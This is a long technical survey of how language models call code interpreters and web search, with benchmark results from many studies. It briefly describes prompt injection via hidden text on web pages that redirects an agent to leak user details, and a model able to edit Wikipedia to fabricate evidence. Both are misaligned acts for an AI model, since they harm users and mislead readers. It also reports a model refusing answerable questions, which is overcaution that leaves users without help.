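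*TORL* returns only the last line of a Python error report to the model, which saves context because the full report also lists file paths and every function call that led to the crash. A last line such as "NameError: name 'a' is not defined" identifies the undefined variable. But "IndexError: list index out of range" doesn't identify the list or the line of code, so in a long program it would make sense to return the line number as well.

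Caps on the number of calls prevent endless retries and save computing time. Li and colleagues noticed that processors sat idle during training while the model waited for code to run, so more calls made training slower. ToRA allowed three runs per problem, while *ToolMATH* allows 16 and returns a stored result if the model repeats a call. Google's *การเรียกใช้โค้ด*, the Thai version of its guide to code execution, says that Gemini may rewrite its code up to five times after an error.

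Not every system guards against harmful code. Li, Liang and colleagues treated their model's code as harmless when they ran it, but warned that a deployed system would need safeguards. Chen, Ma and colleagues allowed only a chosen set of imports, to prevent commands such as one that deletes a directory. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, removes risky built-in functions, including the one that opens files.

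Blocklists like these are a weak defence on their own, because a program can often reach the removed functions through references in ordinary Python objects. They also interfere with legitimate work, and Chen, Ma and colleagues expected theirs to cause problems outside mathematics. A separate container is safer because it limits the damage whatever the code does. OpenAI's *Containers* reference page also describes settings that let developers turn off outgoing network access or restrict it to approved sites. Turning off access prevents a program from leaking data over the network, but also from looking anything up online.

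### When the prompt always asks for code

PAL, Program of Thoughts and Chain of Code all have the model write a program for every question, even when none is needed, which can lower accuracy. In Gou and colleagues' results for ChatGPT, PAL-style programs improved the score on three of seven sets of problems, including MATH and GSM-Hard, but lowered it on the other four, which were mostly simple word problems. The average was 72.3% with text and 73.3% with programs. Choosing the better format for each set would have given 76.0%, and choosing well for each question might have given more.

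Zhou and colleagues let GPT-4 choose whether to run code under their unrestricted prompt, but not under their verification prompt. Current products generally leave that decision to the model, as Google Cloud does once a developer has switched the tool on. Google warns, however, that making code execution available can worsen other kinds of output, such as stories.

The tasks were also short. A GSM8K question averages 47 words, and ToRA's limit for a whole sequence was 2,048 tokens. Most of the problems came from mathematics or finance and supplied every figure the calculation needed, so the model did not have to look up a price or a date before writing the program.

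## Searching the web in the middle of reasoning

A search engine can supply facts that a code interpreter can't, such as a price or a date from after the model's knowledge cutoff, but its output is harder to use. A program that adds up a column returns one number, whereas a search returns a page of results, and each document behind them may run to thousands of tokens, mostly irrelevant. Search results also change as people edit pages and companies update their indexes, while a program normally gives the same output every time. A bad query is harder to notice than a faulty program, which often crashes with an error message, because the query still returns pages that may look relevant.

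Search results are also harder to check than calculations. A model can check a calculation by redoing it with another method, but repeating a search will usually return the same false page. The model has to find a second source, and even if the two sources agree, both may have copied a third.

### From one retrieval to a loop

The simplest method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches once before the model starts writing. The harness uses the question as the query and puts the best passages in the prompt. This works well when one passage contains the answer. But *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. A search for the perfume identifies the singer as Britney Spears, but finding where she was born takes a second search.

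With one retrieval, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 13.4% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Its score fell from 25.0% to 23.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where each question combines facts from several Wikipedia articles.

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early system that could search repeatedly before answering. It gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase and save a quotation. After each command, the model started with a fresh context containing a summary of its progress and the current view of the page. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from its saved quotations.

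GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and used the second model to pick one. Human judges preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. However, people's preferences are only a rough guide to accuracy.

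In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed that a model could search repeatedly while reasoning without being trained to do so. They gave Google's PaLM a few worked examples that alternated written thoughts with Wikipedia searches. On FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, PaLM scored 60.9% with this method and 56.3% with chain of thought. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more passages, it scored 27.4% with search and 29.4% without.

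The search tool was part of the problem, since it needed an article's name and returned only the first five sentences. Yao and colleagues got better results by combining the two methods. If PaLM hadn't answered a HotpotQA question within seven steps, they took the most common of 21 answers generated without search. This scored 35.1%, but search added little, since taking the most common answer for every question scored 33.4%.

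### Condensing pages before the model uses them

By 2025, developers could add search to reasoning models. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Search-o1*, used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model that wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on GPQA Diamond. They took such words as a sign of missing knowledge. Their method changes only the prompt and the harness:

1. The prompt explains how to search, and the model starts reasoning.
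2. When the model needs a fact, it writes a query between two special markers. In one chemistry question, it looks up the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde.
3. The harness pauses the model, sends the query to Bing and collects up to ten documents.
4. In a separate pass, the same model reads the documents along with the query and its reasoning so far. It analyses them and writes a short extract of the useful information.
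5. The harness adds only this extract to the original reasoning, and the model continues. It can search again whenever it needs to.

Li, Dong and colleagues compared this with QwQ on its own, QwQ with a single retrieval of ten documents, and a version that searched repeatedly but read the documents directly. In the last version, the model was given ten short snippets and selected which pages to open in full. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

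| Test | No search | One retrieval | Repeated search, full pages | Repeated search, extracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 58.1 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 33.0 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 33.0 |
| TriviaQA (single facts) | 53.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| HotpotQA | 25.4 | 34.2 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.4 | 35.6 | 58.4 | 58.0 |

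Repeated search helped most on the last two tests, where the model often needs one fact to know what to look up next. On TriviaQA, which asks for single facts, retrieving once scored slightly higher. On GPQA Diamond, the full method correctly answered 11 more of the 198 questions than QwQ alone, seven of them in chemistry.

Extracts mattered most on the programming problems, where search was least useful. Reading full pages lowered the score by about six points, and using extracts brought it back to where it had started. But with extracts, the model continues its reasoning without seeing the page. If the extract leaves out that a figure came from an anonymous forum post, the model can't take this into account later.

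### Learning to search from the final answer

Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to search, without example searches to imitate. The model writes each query between markers, and the harness adds three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the context. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. An attempt ends when the model answers or has taken four actions. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

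The retrieved passages need the same loss masking that *TORL* applies to an interpreter's output. Jin and colleagues define I(t) as 1 if the model wrote token t and 0 if the token came from a passage. Leaving out some stabilising terms, training maximises

Σ I(t) · A(t) · log p(t) / Σ I(t)

where A(t) is the advantage and p(t) is the probability the model gave that token. The mask matters because each search can add up to 500 tokens, often far more than the model writes itself. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it.

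They trained on the training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested on both benchmarks and five others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentages. MuSiQue is another test whose questions combine several facts.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.4 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| One retrieval | 34.9 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
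| Search-o1 method | 15.1 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 20.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8 | 21.7 | 6.6 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 29.7 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 48.0 | 43.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison, because both models were trained on the same questions and only one could search. Search added 15.5 points on average. Search-o1's low score is less meaningful, since the method was designed for a reasoning model and Qwen2.5-7B isn't one.

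On the perfume question, the model trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model trained with search looked up the perfume, then Britney Spears's birthplace, and found McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb's location, which the previous search had already given. Jin and colleagues describe this last search as verifying the answer, but it could equally be a wasted call, because it didn't check whether Spears was born there.

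Retrieving three passages per search gave the highest average accuracy, 43.1%, compared with 37.5% for one passage and 40.0% for five. The proposed explanation is that one passage often misses the answer, while five bring in irrelevant material that may teach the model to ignore search results.

Very small models benefited less. After training, the base version of the 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.8% on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, while the Search-o1 method scored 32.0% with a model of the same size. The exact-match reward is also crude, because an answer of "McComb" without the state would receive no reward.

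Later projects adopted the masking. *MaskSearch* (2025) uses it in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *R-Search* (2025) has the model write down the evidence it takes from each document, then masks the document but not the evidence, so training can improve how the model selects and combines facts.

### Research agents from late 2025 onwards

The questions in these early tests usually take two to four searches. BrowseComp questions can take hundreds, and most models using a basic loop did poorly on them in 2025. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) lists scores of 12.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 14.1% for Kimi K2. The team's own open model, from Alibaba, has 30.5 billion parameters and scored 43.4% with at most 128 tool calls per question.

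Scores rose quickly after that. *MiroThinker* (2025) reported 47.1% in November 2025, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reported 69.0% in February 2026 with a limit of 1,000 steps. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) reported two more results in March and compared them with commercial models.

| System | Reported | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | October 2025 | 43.4 |
| MiroThinker 1.0 | November 2025 | 47.1 |
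| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 69.0 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | March 2026 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | by March 2026 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by March 2026 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | by March 2026 | 85.9 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | March 2026 | 88.2 |

The companies tested their own models with their own harnesses, so differences of a few points mean little. A system with a high BrowseComp score also isn't necessarily the best at other tasks that benefit from search. On Humanity's Last Exam, MiroThinker-H1 scored 47.7%, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro at 54.2%, though MiroMind used only the text questions.

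The open systems depend on synthetic training questions, because difficult research questions with known answers are rare and expensive to write. MiroMind's most elaborate method starts with the answer and builds a tree of related facts from live web pages. A search agent checks that each fact can be found from the ones below it. The program then replaces revealing names with descriptions that could fit many places, since a name like "Louvre Pyramid" would give away the Louvre Museum. Another model then writes a question from the tree. Weaker agents try the questions first, and MiroMind saves questions for reinforcement learning if stronger agents fail them.

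Alibaba's researchers work in a similar way. *WebSailor-V2* (2025), a successor to the agent introduced two months earlier in *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025), relies mainly on synthetic questions. The researchers also tried training directly on BrowseComp's test questions and got much worse results. They suspect that questions written by people are too inconsistent to learn from, but BrowseComp may also have too few questions.

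Both teams train in stages. MiroMind first trains the model on single steps, such as making a plan or summarising results, and then on complete trajectories. It then trains the model on pairs of trajectories, one with a correct final answer and one with a wrong one, and finishes with GRPO on live searches. Tongyi's developers run their early experiments on an offline copy of Wikipedia, because live search services are expensive and sometimes fail. A failed search during training can make a good query look like a bad one, so for live training they store results, retry failed calls and switch to a backup service when necessary. They concluded that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm.

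MiroThinker-H1 adds two checks to the agent's work. One prompts the agent to consider alternatives to its most likely next step while it is working. The other reviews the evidence for the final answer and has the agent continue if there isn't enough. H1 scored 14.2 points higher than MiroThinker-1.7, but some of the gain may come from the additional computation. Tongyi DeepResearch also improved with more computation. Its score rose from 43.4% to 58.3% when several agents worked in parallel and another model combined their reports.

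### How searches go wrong

Many failures begin with the query, and these are easy to see in a trajectory. Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from ReAct on HotpotQA and found that 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and search. When MiroMind filters its training data, it rejects plans that copy the question word for word, put too many conditions into one query or guess the answer before searching.

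A model can often recover from an unsuccessful search by splitting the query. When asked what profession Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow share, Jin and colleagues' model first searched for both men at once, then for Barlow alone, and correctly answered that both are musicians. Developers can also put advice in the prompt. For example, the BrowseComp prompt in *Slipstream* (2026) includes instructions to broaden the search at a dead end, try other keywords or look into related topics.

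When a model relies on a bad page, its trajectory may still look orderly, with a search, a quotation and a confident answer. Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT whether people who dream of something and make a wish will succeed. It answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers warn that citations make such answers look more authoritative, and that training rewarded the model for choosing references that seemed convincing, even if they didn't represent the evidence fairly.

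A useful warning sign is that the model never searched for a second source. *Slipstream* prompts the agent to investigate conflicting information, which only helps if the agent has found the conflict. Lai and Huang's experiment with planted errors shows why relying on one source is risky even for a strong model.

Long searches can also fill the context window. At 2,000 tokens per result, 300 searches would return 600,000 tokens, more than twice MiroThinker-1.7's limit of 256,000. An agent that loses its earlier results may repeat searches, stop applying a condition in the question or run out of context before answering.

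Developers have tried several ways to limit how much text the model has to work from. MiroThinker-1.7 keeps all its reasoning and tool calls but only the five most recent tool outputs. If it has no answer after 300 turns, it starts again with only the question, up to five times. Tongyi DeepResearch can instead work from the question, its latest tool call and result, and a running report that it rewrites at each step, much as WebGPT worked from a summary.

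Step 3.5 Flash simply discards the accumulated context once it reaches 72,000 tokens. This scored 66.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, which was competitive with the other single-agent strategies its developers tried, including summarising. It may work because discarding the context also removes wrong assumptions. Work on the problem continues in more recent papers, including *Traverse* (2026), on learning when to remember, reset or change direction, and *CORE* (2026), on managing context in deep research.

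An agent may also stop too early. BrowseComp questions typically list several clues, and a person or place that fits three of them can look like the answer before the agent has checked the others. The trajectory then ends soon after the first plausible candidate, with no searches on the remaining clues. H1's final review is meant to catch this. But forcing an agent to continue isn't always better. MiroMind warns that long trajectories can accumulate noise and errors.

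Web pages can also contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same context, so it may mistake text on the page for a command. An attacker can hide the instructions from human readers, such as by writing them in white text on a white background. The usual sign in a trajectory is a sudden change of purpose. For example, an agent that was comparing hotels might open an unfamiliar web address that contains the user's details.

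The usual defences are to label web content as untrusted, train models to ignore commands in it, and have a separate model without access to tools read the page first. None of these is fully reliable, and the separate model's extract can still contain the planted instruction. Developers therefore also limit the damage by withholding private data from the agent, restricting which sites it can contact, and asking the user before it sends or buys anything. WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create its own evidence.

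### Computing with what a search finds

Most early search systems were built for questions with short factual answers. Jin and colleagues trained only on such questions, and neither they nor Li, Dong and colleagues gave the model a code interpreter. The arithmetic in ReAct's worked examples was limited to simple steps in words, such as noting that 1844 is before 1989. A model could do well on these tests without calculating anything from the numbers it found.

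Many practical questions require an agent to combine and process the data it finds. *OpenSaC* (2026) gives the example of comparing labour markets across American states. The agent has to find figures for unemployment, employment and earnings, check that the definitions match and align the figures by month. One year of monthly unemployment figures for 50 states is 600 numbers, which are hard for a language model to process reliably as text.

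*OpenSaC* lets the model write programs that run searches, merge the results and filter them, so it doesn't have to read every intermediate result. *BrowseMaster* (2025) uses a similar method and averages about 12 tool calls each time the model acts, compared with one for WebThinker, an earlier agent. Such programs work well when the model knows in advance what to look up, such as when it has to look up all 50 states. If each search depends on what the last one found, the model still has to read each result before searching again.

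Tongyi DeepResearch and MiroThinker-1.7 both have a Python interpreter as well as search. Their BrowseComp scores don't show how much the interpreter helps, because the benchmark mainly tests finding facts. Measuring that would take questions that need both tools and require the agent to recognise when to use each.

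## Choosing between text, code and search for each question

The wording of a question rarely shows which tool it needs. GPT-4o miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" when it answered in text but got it right with a short program, even though counting letters looks like a language task. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a test question about how much Apple's market value changed in 2023. Answering it may take two searches and a subtraction, although it looks like a single lookup. The right choice also depends on the model, since only some models may be able to multiply two four-digit numbers reliably in text.

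### Text or code in 2024

*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of handling the choice between text and code, using six models and 14 tasks in mathematics, logic and planning. The methods included giving the model only the question, telling it to use only text or only code, and using OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets the model decide. For each model, no method was best on every task.

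GPT-4o scored 100% on multiplication when told to use code and 38% when told to use text. On Date Understanding, where the model works out a date from a description, it scored 64% with code and 88% with text. The researchers suggest that writing code restricts how a model reasons. Some programs are also hard to write. In a task about assigning robots to lift boxes, one program ran into an infinite loop, while the text answer was partly right.

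With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code. It made errors on numbers in between, where it still used text. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues call this overconfidence, though they seem to have inferred it from the model's choices between text and code. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 got every product right because they switched to code as soon as the numbers became slightly harder. A developer who tested GPT-4o only on very easy and very hard products would have missed its errors.

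The researchers saw the same reversal in Game 24, where the player has to combine some numbers, using each once, to make 24. For 1, 4, 6 and 12, one answer is 12 × (6 − 4) × 1. Four numbers have 24 possible orders, 64 choices of operators and five ways to place the brackets. That makes at most 7,680 expressions, which a computer can try almost instantly. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through them, in outline like this:

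```
for order in permutations([1, 4, 6, 12]):
    for ops in product("+-*/", repeat=3):
        # try each bracketing and stop at 24
```

GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote this instead:

`result = (12 - 6) * 4 + 1`

This returns 25, so the model had to guess again. Both programs are valid Python, but in the second the model does the searching in text and the interpreter only checks one guess.

With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o answered every Game 24 question in text and got 18% right, while GPT-4o-mini got 62%. When told to use code without Code Interpreter, GPT-4o scored 5%, compared with 23% using text alone, because it often wrote code that only checked guesses. Adding the standard instructions from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, raised GPT-4o's score to 88%, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 13% with them. A prompt that gets one model to write code that searches for a solution may not work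 with another.

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues also had each model rate its confidence in solving the task by text and by code, then use the method it rated higher. This worked fairly well for GPT-4o but was the worst of all the methods for the weaker Mixtral-8x7b. Their most successful method had the model answer in both text and code, then combine the results. Later multi-agent systems extend this idea to many strategies.

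### A second model that guides the first

In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to choose between text and code for GPT-4o, which answers the question. In the first round, the Llama model selects a method and GPT-4o returns a complete answer. The Llama model then accepts the answer, prompts GPT-4o for a better program or switches to the other method.

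Two checks help the guide decide. The first is a script that looks for loops, permutations and other signs of real computation in the code, which should help the guide spot a Game 24 program that tests only one guess. In the second, GPT-4o writes and runs a new program to verify its answer.

The researchers first trained the guide on 12,000 examples of guidance that led to correct answers, then on 5,500 pairs of alternative instructions, with one in each pair marked as better. An attempt that ends in round i scores 15 − i if the answer is correct and −i if it is wrong, so a correct answer scores 13 in round 2 and 10 in round 5. An instruction given earlier in the attempt gets the average score of the continuations sampled from it. The researchers kept only pairs in which at least one score was positive. Otherwise the guide could have learned to prefer a wrong answer in round 2, which scores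 −2, to a wrong answer in round 5, which scores −5.

They tested CodeSteer on 37 tasks, including nine that the guide had not trained on. To get the relative average in the table below, they divided a method's score on each task by the best score any method achieved on that task, then averaged the results. The other two columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method, with GPT-4o | Relative average | Game 24 | Date Understanding |
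|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.3 | 17 | 90 |
| Text only | 52.1 | 23 | 88 |
| Code only, after reasoning | 69.6 | 11 | 72 |
| OpenAI Code Interpreter | 70.5 | 18 | 76 |
| Trained model chooses once | 77.9 | 43 | 86 |
| CodeSteer | 86.4 | 93 | 87 |

The comparison with choosing only once is the most useful, because both methods used the same small model and the same amount of training data. Letting the guide revise its choice after seeing an attempt added 8.5 points. CodeSteer also scored slightly higher than o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, which worked only in text and averaged 82.7. On the nine new tasks, CodeSteer averaged 81.3, compared with 34.5 for GPT-4o alone.

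These tasks favour code, however, because the researchers chose ones that involve symbols, search or calculation and were difficult for GPT-4o. CodeSteer made almost no difference on GSM-Hard or competition geometry. It also took 63.8 seconds per question on average with the guide running on one GPU, and used more tokens than the other methods in the table. The guide had mixed results with other models. On five tasks, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average from 29.1 to 92.0, but Mistral Large's score on the eight queens puzzle fell from 60% to 41%.

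### Too few calls and too many

Counting a model's mistakes in choosing whether to use a tool requires a test of when it needs one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had each model answer every question ten times without tools. If all ten answers were right, they counted the tool as unnecessary for that model on that question, and otherwise as necessary. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The table shows their results for 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator as the tool, as percentages of all problems.

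| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0 | 3.5 | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5 | 30.1 | 8.4 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 32.9 |

Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator too often, and the Llama models too rarely. On factual questions with a search engine, Qwen3-8B failed to search when it needed to more often than it searched unnecessarily. A developer therefore can't fix the problem with a general instruction to use tools more or less. The definition of need is strict, though. A model that is right 95% of the time will make at least one mistake in ten attempts 40% of the time, and so count as needing the calculator, but few people would say it clearly needs one.

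Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that six open models mostly overused tools. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly reduced the calls, but often the useful ones too. For Qwen3-4B, reducing the average by one call per task lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, while Llama-3.3-70B lost almost nothing. When asked to reason first about whether it needed a tool, Llama-3.1-8B often wrote that it would call one but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

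Both groups found that a simple classifier could often predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed a tool, even when the model then chose wrongly. Cheng and colleagues used the classifier's prediction to force or block calls, which cut Qwen3-8B's rate of mismatches on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. Sun and colleagues used it to start the model's answer with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so they won't work for a developer who uses a commercial model through an API.

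An unnecessary tool call adds time and expense, and it can lower accuracy. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) divided GSM8K questions into simple ones, which a model got right in at least half of eight text-only attempts, and complex ones. With a Python interpreter available, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% on simple questions and rose from 11.2% to 17.0% on complex ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on simple questions and rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on complex ones. The group of six commercial and large open models that included these two made about as many calls on simple questions (0.53 on average) as on complex ones (0.58).

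Part of this pattern may come from how they sorted the questions, because they seem to have used the same eight attempts for sorting and for measuring accuracy without tools. A question that a model happened to get right more often than usual would then count as simple, and its score would tend to fall on a second test even if nothing had changed. Scores on complex questions would tend to rise for the same reason. This is unlikely to explain all of Gemini's 51-point gain.

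Zeng and colleagues also give a rule for when a call is worth making:

p(tool) − p(text) > (λ/R) · (C(tool) − C(text))

p is the chance of a correct answer, R is the value of a correct answer, C is the cost of each method and λ is the weight given to cost. If a correct answer is worth a dollar and a search costs an extra cent, the search is worthwhile when it raises p by more than one percentage point. Training that rewards only correct answers sets λ to zero, so even a tiny gain justifies another call. Ignoring cost can't explain calls that lower accuracy. The researchers attribute those to models underestimating what they can do without a tool.

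During such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. In tests on GSM8K and AIME, the penalty reduced calls from 5.1 to 1.7 and lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, while GSM8K accuracy hardly changed.

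For search, Wu, Li and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to use both tools with one trained by the Search-R1 method. The two had similar accuracy on Natural Questions (52.1% and 51.0%), but the Search-R1 model searched much more often, sometimes when it already had the answer.

### A tool can interfere without a call

Offering a model an irrelevant tool can also make its answers less accurate, which the number of calls doesn't measure. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions they could answer from memory, with and without a related tool that couldn't help. For example, they offered a weather lookup with a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Average accuracy fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

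Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, without the tool, but with the tool available it answered that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer. The model would have scored excellently on a test that checked only whether it avoided irrelevant tools.

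Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the prompt raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%, but some models then used tools less even when they needed them. Not every model had this problem. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available, and the small open model GPT-OSS 20B lost only 1.2 points.

### When the reasoning and the tool disagree

A model may choose the right tool and still ignore the result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the smallest distance a from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance is x⁴/4 − 8x² + 81, which is smallest when x² = 16, so a² = 17. The model's program returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning.

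One study used a language model to review more than 32,000 trajectories from open models trained to use Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the program's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model went with its reasoning. A closer examination of four models on four test sets found that at least 15% of the errors in every combination came from ignoring a correct output. But a model can also be right to overrule a program, and a sample of wrong answers leaves out the cases where doing so led to a correct answer.

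A program's output often needs checking even when the program runs without errors. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026), programs that ran but returned a wrong answer made up between 56% and 82% of the code failures in four smaller models. The rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts.

Xu and colleagues' solution uses the model's confidence while it writes the code. For a program of n tokens, they take the highest probability the model gave to any token at each position, multiply these together and take the nth root:

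C = (max p₁ · max p₂ · … · max pₙ)^(1/n)

If C is at least 0.96, the harness adds a sentence telling the model to believe the result. If C is lower, the added sentence tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning. One very uncertain token can trigger the second message. For example, C is about 0.95 for a 50-token program in which 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.1.

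This raised average accuracy on five mathematics test sets by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight models, including a 7-billion-parameter model trained with *TORL*. It also reduced average time by 6% to 14% for the four models whose times Xu and colleagues report. They found that code confidence tended to be higher when a separate model gave the reasoning before the call a higher rating. But code confidence is an indirect measure, because a model can confidently write the wrong program. They didn't test the method on search, where a model's confidence in its query would be a poor guide to whether a page is accurate.

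### Current frontier models

Zeng and colleagues and Paturi and colleagues tested models released in 2025 or earlier. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions and tested the models of spring 2026 on them. With code execution, the models tried to solve the questions by brute-force computation, ran into timeouts and errors, and generally did worse than without it. The researchers turned code execution off for the main tests that spring.

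By September, newer models balanced reasoning, code and search much better. With code and search available, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions in a single attempt at each, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 with both tools but only 68 with search alone. Without code, it often searched repeatedly until it ran out of tokens, and it left 16 questions unanswered. The search-only run also used a lower effort setting, which may explain part of the difference.

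Two other models had trouble stopping. Gemini 3.8 Flash regularly exceeded its provider's limit on code calls, so Stump and colleagues turned its interpreter off. They left out Grok 4.7 because one test run used more than 9 million input tokens. Frontier models therefore still misjudge tool use, but on hard problems the mistake is now often to keep using a tool after it has stopped helping. The Leipzig results don't show whether the newest models also make unnecessary calls on easy questions.

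Choosing the right tool doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 solved 54% of a set of algorithmic problems by running code and about 42% by each of two other methods.

### What to look for in logged trajectories

A developer can measure underuse by running the model several times without tools on questions with known answers, then checking whether it calls a tool on the ones it got wrong once tools are available. Logs from real users rarely include correct answers, but a developer can still look for signs of underuse, such as long multiplications written out in text, a current price given without a search, or a program that contains only one guess when the question calls for a search through many cases. A script like CodeSteer's can help detect the last of these. Developers should also look for refusals that mention the tool,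 such as Flash-Lite's claim that it could only provide weather information, because a count of tool calls won't reveal them. If a model never calls its interpreter, as can happen with Qwen3's thinking models, the developer should first check that the calls are reaching the harness in the right format.

A model that overuses tools often sends nearly the same query again, or runs code to print a number it has already worked out. Other signs of overuse are a call rate that is the same for easy and hard questions, and runs that reach the token limit without an answer. If rerunning a sample without the tool gives the same accuracy, the calls were probably unnecessary, though some may have been reasonable checks.

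A script can flag cases where the model may have trusted its own reasoning too much by checking whether the final answer differs from the last tool output. Someone then has to check which was right, since a model should sometimes reject the output of a faulty program. Too much trust in a tool is harder to find because the output and the answer agree. The best answers to check are those that break a condition in the question, such as a negative number of cars, and those that depend on a single web page.

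## Training a model on mathematics to call the interpreter

A developer can also train the model to use an interpreter, so that it doesn't need a second model to guide it or a hint in the prompt. TORL and ReTool, two systems from spring 2025 that use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, became the usual points of comparison for this kind of training.

### One training step

One of the problems that Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) discuss in *ReTool* works well as an example. Let N be the greatest four-digit number for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. The answer is the quotient plus the remainder when you divide N by 1,000. A training step goes as follows:

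1. The training program picks a batch of problems with known answers. The stored answer to this one is 699.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem, with some randomness so that they differ. The harness runs its code along the way.
3. A checker compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward of +1 or −1.
4. The training program converts the rewards into advantages.
5. It updates the weights, making the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The next batch of attempts comes from the updated model.

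A successful attempt at this problem might contain the following code:

```
for n in range(9999, 999, -1):
    s = str(n)
    if all(int(s[:i] + "1" + s[i+1:]) % 7 == 0 for i in range(4)):
        print(n)
        break
```

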